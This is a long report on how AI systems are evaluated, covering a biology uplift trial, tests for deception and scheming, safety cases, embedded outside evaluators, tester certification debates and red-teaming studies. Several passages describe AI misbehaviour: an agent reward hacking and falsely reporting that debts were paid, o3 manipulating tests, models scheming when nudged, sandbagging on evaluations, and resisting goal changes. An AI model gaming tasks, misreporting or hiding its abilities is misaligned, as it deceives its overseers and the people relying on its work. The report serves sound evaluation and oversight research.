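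An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. They then had goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

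The five tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that makes cells glow. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
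|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to the AI group if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

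AI made no significant difference to the main result. But the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which makes the main result weak. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer whose threshold is a doubling could not use this result to show that its model is below that threshold, because the interval includes 2. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but its range also extended to 2.62.

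Still, the trial is evidence that some of the alarm about these models is overstated. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Models that outperform experts on written biology questions often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

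The participants had the advantage of a fully equipped laboratory and an easier version of the DNA task, but a determined attacker might still have managed more. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models were also no longer the newest by the time the trial ended, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new ones in August 2025.

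A red-teaming tool that checks for refusals could have produced very different results for the same models. Keeping cells alive is ordinary laboratory work, so a chatbot that explains it breaks no rule, and the tool would record no failure. If the chatbot answered an openly dangerous request with a useless DNA sequence, the tool would probably record a successful attack. Hong and colleagues measured how much the models helped, rather than how well their safeguards worked. They used versions without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

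A developer needs both measurements. An occasional failure to refuse matters less if the model gives novices almost no practical help. But if it helps them a lot, the safeguards have to be very good, and the developer can only find out whether they are by testing them. Refusal tests are much more common mainly because they take fewer resources. A scan takes a few hours, while the trial required a laboratory and 153 people over a summer.

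### Testing what a model tends to do

The biology trial concerned people who might misuse a model. Researchers also test how a model itself tends to behave by giving it a task in which it could gain something by cheating or deceiving. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic describes simulations of difficult or high-stakes situations, often with many turns, that are likely to catch behaviour ordinary testing would miss.

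Suppose a tester tells the bank's debt-collection agent to settle 50 cases by Friday, which is impossible, and then checks the agent's report against the bank's accounts. An agent that settles 12 cases and reports 12 has behaved well. An agent that closes all 50 without payment is reward hacking, and if it also reports that every customer paid, it is deceiving the bank.

A tester runs a task with a deadline 100 times, then runs it 100 more times without the deadline. If the AI agent cheats in 30 runs with the deadline and 2 without it, deadline pressure is probably part of the cause. A test like this could fill the gap ISTQB left when it cut its lesson on reward hacking.

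METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. As this training went on, models could increasingly prioritise what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for.

Developers publish results of this kind in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card dates from July 2026, Apollo Research tested three tendencies:

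- **Strategic deception** is misleading people in order to reach a goal.
- **In-context scheming** is secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer or user wants, in response to the situation the model finds itself in.
- **Sabotage** is deliberately damaging work that the model is supposed to help with.

Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. There is no obvious pass mark for deception, so these other models and checkpoints serve as the baseline. If an early checkpoint deceived the tester in 2% of runs and a later one in 8%, the developer would have good reason to examine the training in between.

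Rates like these are hard to apply outside the test. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several of the six leading models it had tested could scheme when "strongly nudged to pursue a goal". This was an important finding about what the models could do, but it gave no estimate of how often they would scheme when given ordinary requests. Changing the instructions, the deadline or the tempting shortcut may change the rate, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

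### Safety cases

Developers cannot decide whether to go ahead with a system based on a laboratory trial or a test for deception alone, so safety researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

A safety case for releasing a model with a strong knowledge of biology might claim that the release will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer could support this with three narrower claims:

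1. The model gives novices little practical help beyond what they can find online.
2. Its safeguards stop nearly all the people who could make use of the help it does give.
3. The developer will repeat the tests whenever the model or the tools around it change.

A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. The trial by Hong and colleagues would be weak support for the first claim, because it did not rule out a doubling. A developer that relied on the trial would need better evidence for the second claim.

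In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of this kind. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

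METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had identified the risk and gathered evidence about it, so an auditor who checked only for those two steps could easily have missed how little the evidence proved.

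In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed preparing structured safety documents during training, before a developer continues any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

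Mature industries can often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A safety case for AI therefore depends heavily on judgement, and the company that wants to go ahead with the system makes the first judgement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

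Developers have used outside testers for several years. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and let independent teams use their own methods.

External evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a dangerous one could cause harm during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, which evaluators can't learn about by prompting a finished model. Apollo proposes embedding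 evaluators in the company and giving them the same access as employees.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR staff work in its offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides which information qualifies.

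Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who are independent, so they should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and who have expertise in assessing leading models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. No exam covers that expertise, so a company has to judge evaluators by their research and past work. A bank that hires a CT-AI holder, by contrast, can look up what the person had to learn.

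A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as shown by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether they do so in tests or internal use | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
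| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |

Apollo's assignment resembles the review of a safety case. Apollo will examine specific claims, including that training did not encourage subversion and that strong tests do not bring it out. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

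Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called all four good choices but found that the programme did not meet the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, which is useful to OpenAI but not an independent check on it.

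### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current methods give unreliable assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut. In experiments, models have also performed worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Elicitation is partly an attempt to overcome this, but testers can't be sure they have reached the limit of a model's ability.

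A software tester could add that the methods lack standards. One team might give a model 20 attempts and a set of tools, while another might give it one attempt and no tools, yet both could publish a result for "hacking ability". Solaiman has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

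Safety researchers have good reasons not to standardize the search for new dangers. Anthropic has argued that scenarios for testing a model's tendencies involve so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space". Several teams are more likely to find a new danger if they use different methods than if they all use one approved method. Developers also know what to train for once a standard test is published.

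The reply is less convincing for reporting. Every team could state which model version it tested, which tools it used, how many attempts it allowed and which baseline it chose, without limiting how it searches. Software testers already document such details routinely.

A more serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and compares this with the stricter rules for accountants who audit a business. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

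Funding is part of the problem. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and it admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

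METR's best defence is that it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May. The terms of its work have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill is in a weak position if it finds something that would stop a profitable release.

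The results are also hard to reproduce. Repeating a test may require the model's weights, which leading companies rarely share, and outsiders cannot afford to train a comparable model. Confidential evidence adds to the problem. METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only a report and had nothing redacted. Better access can therefore give the public conclusions that are better founded but harder to check.

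Anthropic said it wanted the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and readers cannot tell which mattered more in a given case. METR was at least allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Researchers in this field can work openly. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial began, published their success criteria and reported results that did not support the predicted effect. Another laboratory could repeat the trial with newer models and more people. Much of the work on biological risk could be as open, although researchers would have to withhold details that might help an attacker. Tests that depend on a company's unreleased models and training records will remain much harder for outsiders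 to repeat.

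## Do certificates make better testers?

A bank can check a tester's certificate in a minute, but it is harder to establish whether certified testers find more faults than other testers. People in software testing were arguing about this long before anyone offered a certificate in AI.

### The case for certification

Certificates give testers a shared vocabulary, so a manager can combine their reports. An exam also sets a minimum level of knowledge, which helps an employer who knows too little about testing to interview for it. Anyone who has passed the Foundation exam, for example, should know without prompting to try incomes of £29,999 and £30,000.

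The scheme also gives testers a career path, from the Foundation certificate to CT-AI and others, without leaving testing for programming or management. ISTQB has a code of ethics, under which certified testers should serve their employers' interests in ways consistent with the public interest.

The code could matter when a tester objects to a release. Suppose that the day before launch, the bank's tester finds that the chatbot recommends second loans to desperate customers. A manager can dismiss one employee's opinion more easily than the accepted practice of a profession. But a certified tester has weaker backing than a doctor, because the bank can legally give the work to someone with no certificate.

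Professional standing also brings liability. Cem Kaner, a tester who has written on the law of negligence, explains why in Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*. If a consultant's bad advice costs a client money and the client sues for malpractice, the court will consider whether the consultant is a professional and whether the advice met the profession's ordinary expectations. A certificate from a body that can expel its members makes the consultant look more like a professional, and a detailed standard gives the court a ready-made description of what the profession expects.

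Kaner feared that courts would then treat any method outside the standard as incompetent, even a better one. Customers would gain from this only if the standard describes good testing. In 2014, testers disagreed bitterly about whether ISO/IEC 29119 did.

### The "Stop 29119" petition

By the summer of 2014, the first three parts of the series had been published and two more were in draft. The working group promoted them as the only internationally agreed standards for software testing and as suitable for any organisation.

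James Christie, a tester and former auditor, attacked the series that August in a talk at CAST, a testing conference. Michael Bolton, a consultant who writes the blog DevelopSense, credits the talk with introducing testers to the term "rent-seeking", which means using political power to gain wealth without creating any. People can use a standard this way by creating a market for training, consultancy and certificates.

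Christie followed the talk with an article, which InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) summarises. Christie's article called the standard's approach dated and its heavy documentation largely wasted effort. Christie would have had little objection to the standard as one more option for testers, but thought ISO was promoting it as "the only responsible and professional way" to test. Christie argued that buyers and their lawyers would then write it into contracts, and companies that preferred other methods would have to comply to win the work.

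Some of Christie's audience proposed a petition, and the International Society for Software Testing started it. The petitioners argued that there could be no consensus, as ISO itself defines it, while many skilled testers kept objecting.

The trade magazine Professional Tester responded on 20 August with a defence of the standard, *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014). The magazine's staff still had hopes for the standard, but suspected that too many committees had damaged it and that it might be obsolete before it appeared.

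### Context-driven testing

Many of the petition's best-known supporters belonged to the context-driven school of testing. Its members believe that no practice is best everywhere, and that a good tester chooses methods to suit the project.

They strongly emphasize exploratory testing, in which testers invent tests as they go. A tester who notices an odd answer from the bank's chatbot can spend the next hour following it up with tests that nobody could have planned in advance.

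James Bach, a consultant and prominent member of the school, argued in *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (2014) that the working group had reached consensus by leaving out the people who disagreed. Bach had once taken a management class in which the other students tired of arguing and declared a consensus that left out Bach, who still objected. Bach also argued that the standard's supporters bore the burden of proof because nobody had elected them to speak for all testers.

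One reader of Bach's post replied that graduates who ignore advice to read a book on testing will usually try to read an ISO standard. That is a fair point in favour of standards, but Bach thought it made a bad standard more dangerous.

Bolton accepts standards for things that must fit together, such as screws and phone chargers, but opposes them for "complex, cognitive, context-sensitive intellectual work". The first three parts of 29119 ran to 270 pages. Bolton predicted that organisations would put their effort into showing compliance instead of looking for problems. A veteran tester reported on the blog Quality Intelligence (2014) often seeing test strategy documents that complied with standards like this one but contained no strategy.

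Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that followed the working group's work, answered the critics in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*. He thought they should have taken their complaints to their national standards bodies. He argued that the series replaced older standards that had never been mandatory, and that nothing in it prevented testers from using other methods. He considered documentation unavoidable because any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results.

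However, according to DevelopSense, members of the international working group had to give up six days twice a year and pay their own way to cities such as Seoul, Mumbai and Wellington. A large consultancy can spare the time and money more easily than a tester who works alone.

Banks also wrote that a formal testing environment is no place for "experiment and non-conventional" methods. That makes sense for the bank's payment system, because an auditor may need to repeat every test, but a red team's job is to experiment.

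### Stuart Reid's reply

Stuart Reid, the working group's convenor, had already addressed the fear of compulsion in a 2013 set of slides, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, where he called standards guidelines that are "not compulsory unless mandated by an individual or an organization". This is accurate, but it doesn't answer Christie, because a customer who writes the standard into a contract is mandating it.

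Reid replied to the petition itself on 8 September 2014, and Bolton quoted and disputed parts of the reply in another post on DevelopSense. Reid denied that big business drove the work. He said seven editors did most of it. Six came from a government department, a charity, a university and three small or medium-sized testing consultancies, and the seventh was semi-retired.

Bolton answered that the size of the companies did not matter, because a small consultancy can also profit from a standard its staff helped to write. By Bolton's count, six of the group's nine core members appeared to have ties to consultancies. The editor listed under a charity had until very recently worked for a company that sold services related to the standard. Reid's firm offered to help companies switch to 29119.

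Reid also wrote that there was no link between the standards and ISTQB's certificates. Bolton pointed out that Reid was a former president of ISTQB, and that several other members belonged to its national boards or worked for companies that taught its courses. A reader then found a post in which one of the editors, Anne Mette Hass, described the standard as "based on the ISTQB syllabi". Reid may have meant that neither organisation controlled the other. But the people and ideas overlapped, and still do, since Reid later co-wrote version 2.0 of the CT-AI syllabus.

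An overlap like this doesn't prove bad faith. Hass told Bolton that nobody had set out to harm anyone, and people who know enough to write a testing standard usually earn their living from testing. The critics Bach and Bolton also made money from testing, by teaching a rival approach called Rapid Software Testing. In DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, Bolton said the standard could bring the critics a lot of business, because clients who had to comply would need help. Both sides had money at stake, so neither's confidence is good evidence.

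Some testers thought the danger was exaggerated. One reader of Bolton's post said they had never met an auditor who asked about this sort of standard in their 16-year career, and expected only inept organisations to adopt it. Bolton asked how much of that time they had spent in banks, government or drug companies, where standards matter more.

ISO did not withdraw the series. According to a later proposal to revise Part 2, on BSI's website, the national bodies had agreed to keep it and industry uses it widely. The series has since grown to cover games, biometric systems and AI, which Banks lists in *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119*. Bolton had never expected the petition to succeed. Its purpose was to put the opposition on record in case a lawyer or auditor asked why a tester had not followed the standard.

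### Experiments with scripted and exploratory testing

Researchers can measure one part of the dispute, whether testers find more defects when they write their test cases in advance. Juha Itkonen and colleagues published the first direct experiment in 2007. Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated it in *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013), and Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues added working professionals in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014).

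| Experiment | Participants | Time allowed | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2007) | 79 students | 90 minutes of testing, after about seven hours writing the test cases | 7.04 per person exploring, 6.37 with test cases |
| Repeat (2013) | 51 students | No fixed limit | No difference between the methods |
| With professionals (2014) | 24 professionals and 46 students | 90 minutes, with equal total time for both methods | Significantly more by exploring |

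In the original experiment, each student tested a text editor called jEdit twice, once with test cases and once without. The researchers had added about 25 defects to each of the two sets of features. The gap between 7.04 and 6.37 could easily be chance (p = 0.088), but the difference in effort was large:

- exploring: 7.04 defects ÷ 1.5 hours ≈ 4.7 per hour
- with test cases: 6.37 defects ÷ 8.5 hours ≈ 0.75 per hour

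Students who used test cases also made twice as many false reports, such as duplicates or defects that did not exist.

The comparison is a little unfair to test cases, because a company can reuse them after every change to the software, while the students used theirs once. Only 21% of the students had ever worked as testers. Even Bolton, who favours exploration, wrote in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* that the 2007 study had serious problems. The later result with professionals is stronger evidence, but the test-case group in that experiment had to write and run its tests within the same 90 minutes, which favours exploration whenever time is short.

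These experiments don't compare certified testers with uncertified ones, and ISTQB teaches both methods. But they do count against the idea that planning every test in advance finds more defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that test cases help large organisations manage and control their testing. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) recommends spending 21% of testing time on fully scripted tests, based on practitioners' views about how to divide it. The practitioners valued scripts mainly for checking requirements and reproducing defects, and exploration for finding unknown defects.

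Earlier research suggests that who does the testing matters at least as much as which method they use. According to a 2004 review that both teams cite, combining several testers' results reveals more faults than combining several techniques. Itkonen and Mäntylä also describe a project in which 14 testers, most of them ordinary users with two days of training, had two days to check a finished web publishing system. They reported about 150 defects, and the developers needed three months to fix the worst 65. There was no comparison group, so we don't know what certified testers would have found, but the users evidently found many defects without having passed an exam.

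### Surveys and licences

ISTQB has surveyed testers and managers about the value of its certificates. Such surveys can show that people like the scheme, but people who have paid for an exam or required it for a job have a reason to think it worthwhile. The complaints under Bach's post are no better as evidence, because readers of a blog that attacks certification are likely to agree with it. One tester claimed to have improved only after abandoning ISTQB's rules, and another said they had interviewed many certified testers who were not worth hiring.

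Even if certified testers found 20% more defects, that alone wouldn't show that the course had made them better, because keen testers might be more likely to take courses.

Economists have studied a similar problem with licences, which, unlike certificates, people must hold to do the work. In *Occupational Licensing*, a 2015 review, the White House reported that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined. But *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to hold licences reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

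Licensing midwives could save lives because people already knew a good deal about preventing infection, and midwives who ignored that knowledge killed patients. Certificates work best when they teach settled knowledge to people who lack it. Much of ordinary software testing is settled, and so are parts of AI testing, such as keeping training data separate from test data. But methods for finding deception in AI agents are still changing too quickly for a syllabus to stay current.

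### Who does the red teaming

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, provides direct evidence on whether a red teamer's background makes a difference. The study recruited 225 people to attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Each attacker received randomly generated instructions, which might specify a rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and a demographic group to target. When the instructions specified a group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the rest.

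The two sets of attackers had about the same success, but background mattered when people judged the answers. Members of the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations. Outsiders did so less often, although their figure is 39% in a table in the paper and 30% in the text. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be chance.

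Members of the group an answer was about were more likely than outsiders to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept an answer because it included a refusal or a disclaimer. If a bank's red team has nobody from the group that an answer insults, it may pass the answer, whatever certificates its testers hold.

Weidinger and colleagues also used other kinds of expertise. Medical professionals judged answers about health, and professional fact-checkers judged claims about public affairs. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Overall agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the disagreement came from unclear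 instructions, for example on whether a story containing a stereotype broke the rule. A course in shared terms might reduce that kind of disagreement.

One result supports the people who write standards. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their red-teaming project, which gave people detailed instructions, with those from two earlier projects that left people freer to choose, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. The freer attackers tended to cluster around a few themes, such as help with crime or leaked passwords. They did not cover a wider range of subjects, although context-driven testers would expect detailed instructions to narrow a search. The projects differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, and the researchers accept that strict instructions may hinder specialists.

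Red teamers in all three projects rarely tested chatbots' advice and recommendations, whether their instructions were strict or loose. The researchers also examined 3,165 conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations. Some of the flagged advice was probably just unhelpful, but the problem the debt adviser found at the bank also belongs in this category.

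### An experiment that could settle the matter

No published study appears to compare the defects or harms found by CT-AI holders with those found by anyone else. The certificate has existed since 2021, so researchers have had time to do one.

A good trial would start with about 300 testers who hold the Foundation certificate but have no training in AI. The researchers would divide them at random into three groups:

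- **Certificate:** 100 testers take the 19.5-hour CT-AI course and the exam.
- **Practice:** 100 spend the same 19.5 hours attacking chatbots and agents with an experienced red teamer as coach.
- **Waiting list:** 100 get no training until the trial is over.

Everyone would then spend two days testing the same three systems, perhaps a loan model, a customer chatbot and a debt-collection agent. Beforehand, a separate team that had not read the syllabus would plant 30 failures in them, such as making the agent close cases without collecting any money. Other researchers would sort the failures by whether the syllabus covers them. The judges would not know which group of testers wrote each report, and they would include debt advisers and people from any group that the chatbot insulted.

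The size of the groups follows from a standard formula. Suppose the number of failures that testers find has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one failure at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² ÷ 1² = 98 testers per group

Comparing the certificate group with the waiting list would show whether the course helps, and comparing it with the practice group would show whether practice would be a better use of the time. The most worrying result would be if certified testers found more of the failures the syllabus covers but fewer of the others than people with no training, because that would mean the course had narrowed what they looked for.

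The researchers could also test the claim about professional standing. After the two days, an actor playing a product manager would press each tester to approve a system with a serious known failure. If certified testers gave in as often as the rest, the certificate would have done little to help them object.

Finally, the researchers could compare the combined reports of five certified testers with those of a mixed team, in which a debt adviser and a nurse replaced two of the five. People with the same training may find the same failures, so five testers who score well individually may not make a good team. The trial would need no laboratory and would take each person about a week, a small expense for any government that plans to certify the people who assess AI.

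## Which harms each approach counts

Testers mostly look for the harms on their list, and each scheme for testing AI has a different list. Even a listed harm can go untested. In the CT-AI syllabus, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues mention that generative AI may put office staff out of work and that training large models uses a lot of energy, but candidates learn no test for either. The syllabus recommends measuring a system's use of processor time and memory, but only to check its efficiency and cost.

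The table below covers ISO/IEC 25059, version 2.0 of CT-AI, OWASP's AI Testing Guide, MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

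The entries have these meanings:

- **Test:** the scheme supplies or requires a test for this harm.
- **General test:** the scheme names the harm as something a red team might look for, but gives no separate method.
- **Named:** the scheme mentions the harm without a test.
- **Dash:** the harm has no category of its own, though a broader test might still catch it.

| Harm | ISO/IEC 25059 | CT-AI v2.0 | OWASP | AILuminate | EU code |
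|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Named | Test | Test | Test, for hate speech | Named |
| Privacy loss | Named | General test | Test | Test | Named |
| Wrong advice | Named, as incorrect output | General test | Test | Test | Named, as false content |
| Self-harm | – | General test | – | Test | Named, as mental health |
| Cyberattack | Named, as security | Test, for attacks on the system | Test, for attacks on the system | Test, for help with hacking | Test |
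| Weapons assistance | – | General test | – | Test | Test |
| Manipulation | – | Named | – | – | Test |
| Loss of control | Named | Test, for stop controls | Test, for agents' limits | – | Test |
| Harm to workers | Named | Named | – | – | Named, as economic security |
| Environmental harm | Named | Named | – | – | Named |
| Harm to people who never use the system | Named, as risk to society | Test, through bias | Test, through bias | Test, through defamation | Test, through the required risks |

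ISO/IEC 25059 is a list of qualities, so it supplies no tests. Most of the harms it includes fall under one characteristic, societal and ethical risk mitigation. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list 13 areas within that characteristic, including labour practices and environmental sustainability. Their two sample acceptance criteria concern racial bias in prison sentencing and a chatbot's refusal to promote violence, self-harm or hate speech. A company could meet both criteria without considering its electricity use or the people who label its data.

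The entries for cyberattack refer to different victims. CT-AI and OWASP mainly teach testers to protect a system from attackers, while the EU code covers attacks on others that a model carries out or makes easier.

"Loss of control" also has two meanings. The CT-AI syllabus suggests that a production line should shut down within half a second of the command, and that an engineer should have 30 seconds to veto a critical action by the software running a power grid. The EU code includes models that deceive people or resist changes to their goals, and timing tests would not reveal either behavior.

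None of the five schemes has a separate category for people who never use the system, so they are protected only when another category happens to include them. For example, a prisoner does not operate the software that recommends a sentence, but benefits if a tester checks it for racial bias. Testing a bank's chatbot for racial bias does not protect someone who receives a letter that a swindler used the chatbot to write.

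### The EU code's required risks

Companies that sign the EU code's safety chapter must assess four "specified systemic risks" for every model it covers:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents more likely or more severe.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
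- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The procedure resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes in advance the safeguards each tier would require. For weapons, a model might reach one tier by helping novices grow cells faster, and the next by doubling the share of novices who can make a virus.

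The code requires evaluators to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. They need to know the subject as well as AI, and the code lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks. CT-AI, by contrast, does not specify who should judge whether weapons guidance would work.

For other harms, the company compiles a list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It then decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

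A new chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men could affect millions of people, but older and weaker chatbots may have the same flaw. The company could then argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, so the code does not require it to evaluate that risk.

### The MIT repository as a yardstick

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain a database of AI risks that can be used as an outside check on all these lists. The fourth version, dated December 2025, is the latest listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

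When the project began in 2024, even the most thorough framework in the database missed about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL.

The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. The EU code's four required risks fit into two domains, malicious use and system failures. CT-AI has at least a general test for five domains, but none for socioeconomic and environmental harm or for human–computer interaction, which includes people relying too much on AI.

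CT-AI therefore covers more harms than the code's required list, but in much less depth. A tester with three days of training and a general method for red teaming cannot examine weapons risks as thoroughly as a biologist with 20 working days and a version of the model without safeguards.

Some harms also need a different kind of evidence. No set of prompts can show whether a chatbot will lower clerks' wages, but economists can look for the effect in employment records after its release. A company can easily measure electricity use if it chooses to. Neither harm is easy to assess with a pass-or-fail test before release, which may be why the schemes only mention them.

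The repository is a better guide to which risks people have written about than to how much each risk matters. Many entries overlap, so a common worry may appear dozens of times. Harms that nobody has described will be missing. Some of the frameworks start from real events, though. One added in version 4 classifies 499 reported incidents by type of harm, how it happened and who experienced it.

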